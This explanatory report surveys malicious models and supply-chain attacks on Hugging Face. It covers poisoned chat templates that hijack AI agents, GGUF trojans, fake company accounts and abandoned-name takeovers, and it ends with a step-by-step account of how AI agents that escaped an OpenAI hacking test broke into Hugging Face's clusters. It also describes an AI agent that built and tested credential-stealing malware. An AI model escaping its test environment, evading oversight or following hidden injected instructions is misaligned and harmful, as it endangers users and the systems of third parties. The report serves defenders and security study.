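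Qwen3-8B was harder to hijack, but Fogel and colleagues don't count this as a safety feature. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In many failed attacks, its reasoning covered only the user's task or ran out of space before finishing. Whenever the attack succeeded, the reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, at least with this model.

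Defences against malicious instructions in emails and web pages didn't help much. They mark or filter outside content, but the template's instruction arrives as part of the system message. One defence on the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers also attacked two complete applications. A shopping agent built on the open-source tool browser-use sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then finished the purchase as usual. This happened in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. In OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, the trigger was a common developer request. In five trials the agent added a link to an outside script to the web application it was building and didn't mention it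 in its explanation. Anyone who opened the finished application would run that script, even if they had never downloaded the model.

The trials were few, and the agents used models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models available now. Fogel and colleagues expect more capable models to be easier to attack this way because they follow instructions more faithfully. They found such a correlation but say they haven't shown the cause.

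A user can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original developer published. An added condition appears as extra lines, usually fewer than ten, but many companies change templates for legitimate reasons, and those changes also appear as differences. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. That is few enough that a hub could review a large share of them by hand, although an attacker's new template would need its own review. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, and neither committed to a fix.

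### Five malicious GGUF models

In November 2026 Düzgün found poisoned templates in real use on Hugging Face. The scan, published as Malspark, found five malicious repositories from two accounts. The repositories had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. According to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, the hub then held 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

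A new account called Mir2k published two of the models, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to come out soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). It uploaded the two real models on 22 and 24 November and advertised them as "uncensored", meaning modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

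Each file contained a Windows program after the last tensor (an array of weights). A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that record where each tensor starts and ends. The software that runs the model reads only the header, tables and tensors and ignores anything after them, so the model worked normally. The safetensors loader would reject a file with extra data at the end because it requires the tensors to fill the file exactly.

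The program could not run from there unless something extracted and started it. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

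The delay helped the attacker because anyone who inspected the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong and might have trusted later versions. But it also limited the attack's reach, since people who downloaded a file before 26 November got the program but not the template with the instruction to run it.

The program, called ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It collects passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, though KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it can't read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and takes pictures with the webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines the cryptocurrency Monero. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, and ending its process crashes Windows.

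The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model, which were downloaded 482 times in total. Their chat template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is", which are common enough to trigger the attack in almost any long conversation. It then added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window, aimed at AI agents with access to PowerShell. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did isn't publicly known.

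Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. One person can download a file several times, and many people who had a Mir2k file may never have seen or run the PowerShell line, so the number of infected computers is unknown.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid model still available that day on Ollama, another model-hosting service. The copy had 173 downloads and the same checksum as the malicious file. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove the files from computers that have already downloaded them. ThreatRoundup advises teams to ignore the template in the model file and supply one they have reviewed themselves. This would have stopped the hidden instructions, but the Mir2k files would still have contained the Windows program.

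### A fake Llama model with three payloads

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing credentials instead of usable weights. A new account had published it as llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a name meant to look like a version of Meta's Llama. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent, ARTEX, carries out attacks on computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

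The repository offered three ways for the payload to run, and each one needed a different mistake by the victim:

- **Repository code.** The configuration's auto_map entry pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.
- **Pickle.** Two weights files contained the same code. PyTorch 2.6 and later block it in the default weights-only mode.
- **Chat template.** The template tried to break out of the template engine and run code. Transformers prevents this with a sandbox, but an inference server that uses ordinary Jinja2 doesn't.

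A user with current versions and default settings was safe from all three routes. The attack worked only on users who had changed a setting, kept an old version or used a server without a sandbox. Including all three routes in one repository made it more likely to reach such a user.

The payload collected passwords and keys from the host machine's settings, along with any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. At a firewall, the upload looks like traffic to a site the machine already uses to download models.

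The payload first stole data from the agent's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the payload and published its own OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks. The leaked data also showed that the agent was running a phishing server. JFrog could trace the campaign to an AI agent largely because of this mistake, so a more careful operator might have left much less evidence.

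The attacker next uploaded nine malformed repositories from the same account to test how a loader handled tokenizers. About five hours after publishing the first model, the attacker published another under a new account name. It contained repository code but no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The payload searched for folders and databases that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, which suggests that the attacker had a target in mind.

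Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim.

### What each format can run

The table lists the main formats and files, what each can run, and under what condition. A repository often contains several of them, so loading it is as risky as loading its most dangerous file.

| Format or file | What it can run | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including older PyTorch files, joblib and dill | Any Python function on the machine | Someone loads the file without a restricted loader |
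| Repository code | Any Python code | The user turns on trust_remote_code, or the library's check has a flaw, as in Diffusers before 0.38.0 |
| Keras model with a Lambda layer | The Python function stored in the layer | The loader accepts the layer and the model runs |
| SavedModel | TensorFlow operations, including some that read and write files | The model runs |
| TorchScript | A program in a limited subset of Python | The model runs in PyTorch's interpreter |
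| ONNX | Standard operators, plus any custom operators the user has installed | The model runs |
| Chat template, in GGUF or a separate file | Template logic that adds text to the conversation | The software prepares a reply. Commands run only if the engine has no sandbox, or if an agent or person acts on the model's output |
| Data after the last tensor in GGUF | Nothing by itself | Another program has to extract the data and start it |
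| Safetensors | Nothing | Repository code and chat templates beside the file can still run |

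## How malicious models reach a hub, and how many have been found

After building a malicious model, an attacker still needs somebody to open it. Hugging Face holds more than three million repositories, and most users will never see any particular one. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a blog post by a red-teamer (someone who tests organisations by attacking them with permission), calls making the model "just the first step". The writer expects the hub to contain some malicious files "probably forever" and worries more about features that help attackers get people to run them.

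### Names that look right

On Hugging Face, a model's full name is the publisher's account name followed by the model's own name. Two accounts can't have the same name, but anyone can register a similar one, so typosquatting works much as it does in package registries. According to the red-teamer, the hub's font makes it easier because characters such as 1 and l look almost the same.

Near-copies of popular names are often normal on a model hub, though they are a warning sign in a package registry. People publish thousands of modified versions of well-known models and usually keep the original name, adding the size, the format or the kind of modification. One malicious repository from April 2026 was called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF, a name much like those of legitimate repositories. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name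 models, warns that detection methods designed for packages will miss some attacks that use lookalike names. The study identified no typosquatting incidents involving pretrained models.

An attacker can also give a malicious model the name of one that people are still waiting for. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, by Peles, describes a fake successor to DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese model. The fake installed a cryptocurrency miner. Its file format was a clue, because it used PyTorch's format and DeepSeek publishes its models in safetensors.

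### Fake company accounts

Companies publish on Hugging Face through organisation accounts, which anyone can create under any unused name with an email address from any domain. While scanning more than 500,000 models, the security company Protect AI found accounts that imitated Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of the fake accounts hosted models with malicious code, according to Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*.

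One account used the name of Alshaya, an international retail group, and offered a PyTorch file that sent the user's environment variables to the attacker's server. These settings often include passwords and access keys. Another account, facebook-llama, imitated Meta's account, meta-llama, and supplied repository code that contacted an outside website whenever someone used the model.

Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge, but users can easily overlook its absence. Protect AI adds that a program downloading a model by name cannot determine whether the publisher is verified.

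A fake company account can also fool the company's own staff. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, includes a case of this in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, under the name "organization confusion". PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* lists the steps:

1. A researcher registered an organisation account under the name of a target company.
2. Employees found the account, believed it was official and joined it.
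3. They uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and change as the account's owner.
4. The researcher added a remote-control program to one model, using a Keras Lambda layer, and uploaded it again.
5. Anyone who later loaded the model would start the program, while the model continued to work normally.

PromptRiskDB dates the case to 23 August 2023 and classifies it as an exercise, so it shows what an attacker could do. It is still worrying because the altered model really was the employees' own work, and a colleague who checked who had trained it would have found nothing wrong.

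*Practicalities of Malicious Models* describes setting up a fake organisation account in a company's name as the most effective way its author has found to get malicious models in front of people. The account's owner can invite anyone by email, and the invitation looks official because it comes from Hugging Face. Some employees ask to join without being invited, after looking for their company on the hub and finding the fake account. The paper suggests that Hugging Face require a matching email domain from anyone who registers a company's name.

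### Names that their owners gave up

In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can sometimes take over a trusted name on Hugging Face. When a user or organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name and recreate a model under its old name. Programs that still requested the original model could then download the replacement.

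If the owner deletes the account, users may notice because the model no longer exists and their programs stop working. The programs start working again once the attacker has uploaded a replacement, and an engineer may be relieved that the error has gone away and not ask why.

Users are less likely to notice an attacker reusing a deleted account's name if the owner first transferred the model to another account, for example after a company acquisition. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old model name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the old owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and requests for the old model name go to the attacker's model without interruption.

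Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Each catalogue still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, and Google's marked some of them as verified. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that opened a remote shell. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment.

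A customer of either service could have been attacked without visiting Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also offered models with abandoned names. A search of GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publisher has disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. This protects Vertex AI, but not programs that request a model directly from the hub by its old name. The takeovers Unit 42 describes were its own tests, and it removed the payloads afterwards.

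### Stolen tokens and later changes

An attacker with a stolen publishing token can replace a real publisher's files instead of imitating the publisher. The model keeps its original name, publisher and download history.

*Practicalities of Malicious Models* predicted in 2024 that serious criminals would take over existing accounts, as they had already done on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It recommended that Hugging Face require a second login factor for popular repositories. This would make it harder to break into an account with a stolen password, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with a stolen access token, because programs that use tokens bypass the login page. Payloads that copy environment variables, like the one in the fake Alshaya model, are a natural way to collect these tokens. Infecting one developer's machine could therefore let an attacker publish another malicious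 model under a trusted name.

An attacker can also publish a clean model, wait until people trust it and then change it. The Mir2k account did something similar in November 2026, although its files contained malware from the start. It waited days before adding the chat templates that led users to run the malware. Most loading commands fetch the newest version by default, so these changes reach existing users too. People who reviewed the repository when they adopted it would have to review it again after every change.

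### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and was then among the most popular on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation.

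The main difference was an added instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script first created a dummy model and printed fake training results to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change the payload without leaving a trace in the repository's history.

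On Windows, the command set off several more downloads, ending with an infostealer that took saved passwords and cookies from browsers, data from cryptocurrency wallets and the chat service Discord, and screenshots. A stolen cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second login factor. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without showing an error.

PyTorch's weights-only mode and the trust_remote_code setting offered no protection because the victim ran the script directly. The attack depended entirely on people trusting the repository, and they had reason to because it was popular.

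The repository reached first place on the trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads (nearly four per second) and 667 likes. HiddenLayer says the figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and ten fit neither pattern.

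This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, and weaker evidence that the downloads were. But somebody who arranges hundreds of fake likes has the same reason to fake downloads, and a simple program can request a file many times. Inflated figures can also lead to real infections, because a high place on the trending list exposes the repository to people who might not have searched for it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeated HiddenLayer's warning next to the figures, but Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* listed the 244,000 downloads among its main points without the warning. Readers could easily mistake that figure for the number of people infected. The headline on Düzgün's analysis similarly described downloads as "victims".

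Even a count of genuine downloads would overstate the harm, because it would include downloads by people on Linux or macOS, people who never ran the script, and automated systems that copy popular repositories. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many computers were infected.

The company also found six related repositories under another account, anthfu. The attacker had uploaded them all on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Some of the accounts suspected of faking likes also followed anthfu. One of the attacker's servers had distributed a program that connected to a server known from an earlier attack on npm users, so the same group may be behind both attacks.

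### The imitation Qwen2 models

Pluto Security found another campaign in the autumn of 2026. It involved 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, according to the Russian-language report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.

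The attacker targeted people who own servers with powerful graphics processors. They often serve models with Xinference or GPUStack, and a tiny model is a convenient way to test a new server. The payload was in the repository code, so it ran only if trust_remote_code was on.

The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, removed competing miners and restarted its own if somebody stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

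Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container and take over the server running it. When Antipov published the report on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy in another account was still online.

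By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security warned that the download count was not the number of infected servers. Its better measures of the harm were the roughly $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl that the attacker's main wallet had received, and the nine machines, probably from one cluster, that its researchers saw begin mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened.

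Neither measure is complete. The attackers may have other wallets, and a server with a reverse shell may never mine anything. Still, $5,000 is a small return for a campaign with 32,000 downloads, which suggests that most downloads didn't lead to sustained mining.

Pluto Security believes the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. It bases this on comments in the code, the use of Alibaba's cloud servers and the hours when the attacker was active. It hasn't identified anyone.

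### What the scans found

Several groups have tried to count the malicious models on Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (2024), an academic study, introduced MalHug, a detection system that extracts the code from model files and dataset loading scripts, traces where data goes in it and looks for known malicious patterns. In more than three months of running on a copy of the hub inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, MalHug found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

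ModelTracer, another research tool, loads a model and records what the model's code does as it loads. It can detect a payload whose code looks harmless when read, but only if the payload acts during the test. It flagged 14 models.

In 2024 JFrog's scan for suspicious code flagged roughly 100 models. The following year, another group of researchers compared about a million model names with those of the 100 most downloaded models and found 1,574 possible imitations, of which 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics. Düzgün found five malicious models in November 2026.

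| Study | What it examined | What counted as malicious | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | Suspicious data flows or known patterns in the code | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 models | Suspicious behaviour during loading | 14 | About 1 in 900 |
| JFrog, 2024 | Models on Hugging Face | A payload that JFrog's scan flagged | About 100 | Unknown |
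| Name comparison, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | A name close to that of a popular model | 1,574 | About 1 in 650 |
| The same, narrower count | 1,020,755 models | A similar name and suspicious or harmful characteristics | About 160 | About 1 in 6,200 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | A payload in a GGUF file or its chat template | 5 | About 1 in 650,000 |

The name comparison also covered 219,812 datasets and 127,011 organisation accounts. It found 625 imitations among the datasets, and a sample suggested that 42.2% of these were deliberate. It found 302 among the organisations, and 4.8% of these showed clear malicious intent. Most of the similar names were probably innocent, or at least the researchers couldn't show otherwise.

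### Why the counts don't agree

The highest and lowest shares in the table differ by a factor of about 1,000, partly because the studies used different denominators. A study that leaves out safetensors models, which can't carry a pickle payload, will report a higher share of malicious files than one that includes them, even if both find the same malicious files. Düzgün's five models were all GGUF files, so dividing five by the number of repositories on the hub gives a very low share, which is almost no evidence of how common malicious pickle files or repository code are.

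The studies also count repositories rather than attackers, so one busy attacker can change the apparent trend for a whole year. The Qwen2 campaign had 31 repositories, about a third as many as MalHug found in total, and one person may have created them all.

Some of the files are tests by security researchers. JFrog's best-known find, a model called goober2, appeared to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, as did many of the other models JFrog flagged. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* says researchers may therefore have made goober2. *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, whose author has seen some of his own payloads in articles about malicious models, attributes many of the malicious uploads to red-teamers and bug bounty hunters.

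The uploader's intent can be hard to judge from the file. In March 2026 a researcher found a supposed Qwen2 model that contained no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a server in Singapore. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, which suggests a test. But according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the file had 108 downloads in three days, and anyone who loaded it would have given whoever ran the server control of their computer. Defenders have to block such a file whatever its purpose, but an estimate of how many criminals use the hub should probably leave it out.

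Counts of malicious models are too high where they include tests, but they also leave out files that scanners miss. When the LQCTestingSpace file was discovered, every scanner on Hugging Face had either found no issue or not finished. Hugging Face's scan didn't flag the fake Alshaya model, and ReversingLabs found two malicious models that it had also missed. In the Qwen2 campaign, scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked for known malware and dangerous formats but didn't detect what the Python code was doing. A study that relies on one detector can't count what that detector misses, and nobody has a complete list to check the count against.

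These problems also affect claims about growth. The Next Web (2026) writes that the problem has "scaled" since 2024, and some reports describe a fivefold yearly rise in the rate of malicious uploads. More attacks could produce such a rise, but so could better scanners, more researchers uploading tests, or one large campaign. The campaigns of 2026 were bigger and more elaborate than anything described in 2023, so an increase is likely, though its size is much less certain.

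A low share of malicious repositories doesn't mean that a user's risk is equally low, because people don't pick models at random. Attackers choose names that people search for and try to reach the trending list, so a malicious model can get far more attention than the average repository. Conversely, many malicious files may sit on the hub without anyone opening them.

### What the payloads did

The mildest payloads only send information back to their author. The code in the facebook-llama repository contacted a website that records visits, which showed that somebody had run it. Others collect the machine's name, user and hardware, which is called fingerprinting. A researcher can use these details to prove that a test worked, or a criminal to decide whether the machine is worth attacking.

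Credential theft is more serious. The fake Alshaya model took environment variables, the fake Privacy Filter took browser data and wallets, and the ARTEX agent's models collected passwords and keys from servers. Reverse shells and remote access trojans, such as those Rapid7 found in PyTorch files, let the attacker choose what to do next on the machine. Cryptocurrency miners use the victim's processors to make money, which explains why the Qwen2 campaign targeted people with GPU servers.

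Outside observers have confirmed few victims, among them the nine machines that Pluto Security saw mining. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim of the ARTEX models. The organisation confusion case was an exercise.

This doesn't show that victims are few, because stolen passwords leave no public record, whereas a miner sends money to a wallet that researchers may be able to watch. Victims may not notice the theft for months, may never connect it with a model, and may prefer not to talk about it. The available evidence supports the claim that attackers can and do publish working malware on the hub, but it isn't enough to estimate how many people they have harmed.

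### Campaigns that only use the hub as a host

Some malware on Hugging Face is unrelated to models. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (February 2026) describes an Android trojan that the security company Bitdefender discovered. The attackers used fake security apps to reach their victims and stored thousands of variants of the malware on Hugging Face. They seem to have chosen the hub because it is free and because downloads from a reputable site attract little suspicion.

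A larger campaign became public in December 2026. Attackers had created 3,501 pages on Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting small web applications, and 1,559 repositories on GitHub. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the pages advertised cheats for computer games and that one of the installers contained a Windows infostealer. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also describes pages that steer visitors towards malware.

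The people at risk were gamers who wanted a cheat, and no model loader was involved. Adding the 3,501 pages to MalHug's 91 models would make the hub look almost 40 times more dangerous to machine-learning engineers, although the pages have no bearing on the models they use. The fake Privacy Filter is harder to classify because it looked like a model and attracted people who wanted one, but its payload was an ordinary script. A study that examined only weights files would have missed it.

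## How an attacker moves from one loaded artifact into other systems

A payload starts inside one process on one machine, and some attackers need nothing more. The miners in the imitation Qwen2 models, for example, mainly used the processors of whichever server loaded them. The machine that loads a model rarely holds customer records or a company's source code, so an attacker who wants them usually has to move from that machine to other machines, accounts or services, which is called lateral movement.

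In the best-documented case, an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset and gave the attackers administrator rights on several internal clusters. The attackers were AI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI, which had disabled some of their safeguards for it.

### What a payload inherits

A payload runs with the account and permissions of the process that opened the artifact, so it doesn't need to log in. The security company Elastic notes that the attacker's commands may look like the activity of a legitimate service account or container. A monitoring system that checks only for unknown users wouldn't detect them.

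The attacker's next steps depend on which secrets the process that loaded the artifact can read, which machines it can connect to and where it can write. For example, an attacker who finds a database password in the environment variables of a worker that converts models can use it only if that worker, or another machine the attacker controls, can connect to the database.

If the compromised worker can overwrite models in the company's registry, the attacker can leave a second payload there for other machines to fetch. The attack can then spread to machines that the worker can't connect to.

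Cloud platforms supply some secrets automatically. A cloud server can usually query a metadata service at an internal address for information about itself, including temporary credentials for its cloud role. A container on that server can often query the same service unless an administrator blocks it, and the server's credentials may allow much more than the container's own.

Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, and by default it gives every pod another secret, a token for the cluster's control interface. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that any flaw that lets an attacker read a pod's files also exposes this token.

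### What is within reach at each stage

The harm a payload does can range from minor to severe, depending on the machine it runs on. The table gives typical cases, though companies set up each stage differently.

| Where the artifact opens | What a payload may reach | Boundary that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop or notebook server | Saved passwords, cloud keys, source code, the office network | Short-lived keys with few permissions, and a separate machine for untrusted models |
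| Conversion or preview worker | The worker's secrets, many users' files, the surrounding cluster | No stored secrets, no metadata service, and connections only for the job's input and output |
| Training cluster | Training data, other teams' checkpoints, cloud storage | A separate account for each job, with write access only to its own files |
| Registry or package mirror | Every system that fetches files from it | A service account with no rights over the rest of the cluster, and independent checks on the files |
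| Inference server | Customers' requests, other models on the server, the service account's cloud permissions | An account that can read one model and little else, and few outgoing connections |

An attacker can move quickly to other systems from a notebook server, where engineers write and run code through a browser. In May 2026, an attacker broke into a server running the notebook program Marimo and found two cloud credentials there, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, which summarises a report by the security company Sysdig. The attacker used the credentials to fetch a login key from Amazon's store for secrets, and had copied data from a PostgreSQL database less than an hour after the break-in.

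That attacker got in through a flaw in Marimo, not a malicious model, but a payload in a model loaded on the same server would probably have found the same credentials.

On a training cluster, shared storage may be the easiest way for a payload to spread. A payload that can write to other teams' folders could add itself to their checkpoints and run when their jobs resume. The ByteDance intern's malicious checkpoints show that training runs are vulnerable to such files, but they aren't evidence that a payload from a public hub has ever spread this way.

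Registries mainly store files, but some also open them, which makes them less safe than they seem. The OpenAI agents also attacked a registry inside OpenAI, an installation of Artifactory, which stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. According to the company's account, summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the agents put a malicious Ruby package in an outside repository, requested it through Artifactory and exploited a deserialization flaw to run code on the registry's server.

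A known Linux flaw then gave them full control of that server. From there they took credentials from the metadata service, exploited service accounts that had too many permissions, and eventually became administrators of the cluster. A registry that unpacks or indexes models instead of Ruby packages would face the same problem if its software had a similar flaw.

In Unit 42's tests of inference servers, a malicious model gained wider access on Microsoft's Azure than on Google's Vertex AI. Real attackers have targeted these servers too. The Qwen2 campaign installed miners on them, and the ARTEX payload that ThreatRoundup describes searched for service credentials. An inference server has to accept outside requests but seldom needs to start connections itself. If a company blocks outbound connections, a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker.

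Conversion and preview workers are unusually exposed because they automatically open files from strangers. HiddenLayer's earlier test of Hugging Face's conversion service showed that an attacker could use a model to take over the service's bot account. The July 2026 intruders were inside real production systems and used a worker that processed datasets.

### How a dataset opened Hugging Face's systems

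Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), with a replay page of the same name. According to the replay, the intruders took 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. They spent most of the first two days escaping from OpenAI's test environment, setting up a base on another company's server and looking for a way in.

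The malicious artifact was a dataset, and the attack didn't involve a pickle file. Hugging Face's workers process uploaded datasets, and a dataset's configuration specifies where the data is and how to read it.

The intruders first tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud's metadata service, but the loader checked web addresses against an allowlist and rejected the request. They then used a feature of the HDF5 data format that lets a file take its raw data from another file on the same disk. They pointed it at the worker's environment variables and two of its source code files, and the worker returned the contents as part of the dataset. The allowlist didn't block this because it applied only to web addresses.

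This step didn't run any of the intruders' code, so a scanner looking for dangerous function calls would have found none. It was still a serious breach, because the environment variables included keys for Amazon's cloud and a permanent password for an internal database, according to Delinea. The intruders also learned from the source code exactly how the worker handled a configuration.

The intruders next used a configuration field that should have held a number. The worker processed its contents as a Jinja2 template, so they supplied a template that broke out of the template engine and ran Python in the worker's pod.

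The intruders had no direct network connection to the worker, so they communicated with it through the hub. Each upload carried instructions to the worker, which saved the result to a dataset the intruders controlled, as Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. They downloaded the result through the hub's ordinary interface and used it to prepare the next upload.

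### From one pod to several clusters

Most of the escalation happened on Saturday 11 July, which accounts for 7,677 of the recorded actions. The times below are in UTC and come from Delinea and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | What the intruders did |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the pod's token for the cluster |
| 19:53 | Created a privileged pod and took full control of its node |
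| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database with the password from the worker's environment |
| 20:23–21:32 | Read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network with a stolen key |
| 22:43 | Gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second |

To take over the node, the intruders first obtained its cloud credentials from the metadata service, which the pod could contact. They used these credentials to identify themselves to the cluster as the node, then requested tokens for the storage driver, a program that connects disks to pods. Kubernetes issued tokens valid for 24 hours. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* emphasises that this is the normal, documented way to get such a token.

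The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. No rule blocked privileged pods, which can have access to the node's own disk. The intruders created one, used it to take control of the node and spread to eleven nodes in total. Their processes restarted one another, so deleting the pods alone wouldn't have removed them.

Control of the node and the new tokens gave the attacker access to the cluster's secrets. According to trackr.live, encrypting the secrets on disk couldn't prevent this because the cluster decrypts them for any account with permission to read them.

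The intruders did most of the further damage with two of the 136 keys in one object. The first was for Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale software. The intruders used it to add devices they controlled to the network, and those devices could reach the internal systems that build and test the company's software. Tailscale says that workload identity federation, which lets a program prove its identity without a stored key, could have reduced the risk.

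The second key belonged to an internal service that connects to many clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for all of them and given it full administrator rights, so anyone who held it could control them all. The intruders reached most of the clusters.

The intruders also found a signing key, which the company's systems use to prove that an identity token is genuine. Someone with this key can keep making new tokens after a stolen one expires. Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the intruders' own private datasets, and it has since replaced the key. Replacing a key may not take effect everywhere at once, because some servers keep a copy of the old one for a while and still accept tokens signed with it.

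Another stolen token gave write access to a few of the company's internal code repositories. The intruders opened a pull request, a proposal to change the code, in an attempt to compromise the build system, but rules limiting what that system could execute stopped them. If they had succeeded, they might have been able to put code into software that Hugging Face publishes, which would have started a second supply chain attack.

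Very little of the recorded activity was lateral movement. Delinea counts 271 actions in the three phases that reached the internal systems, about 1.5% of the total. Many of the other actions failed or produced nothing useful.

The intruders sent commands and results through public text-sharing sites, datasets on Hugging Face, and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public site that records web requests, instead of running their own control server. When one channel stopped working, they used another, so blocking their connections one by one wouldn't have worked well. According to noze, filters based on a site's reputation wouldn't have raised an alarm either, because these sites have good reputations.

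Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the attack and connected the separate warning signs. But it did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the engineers on duty, which delayed the response. The security team cut off the intruders' access on Monday 13 July.

### What the intruders reached

Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had accessed any customer content except five datasets. Judging by their names and files, these datasets seemed connected to the cybersecurity tests that OpenAI was running. The company believes the intruders wanted the answers to those tests.

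They also read an internal database used by the dataset service, records of searches on that service, and many credentials. Network logs showed no bulk copying from the database, and Hugging Face found no changes to it. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Its published packages and container images matched their expected checksums.

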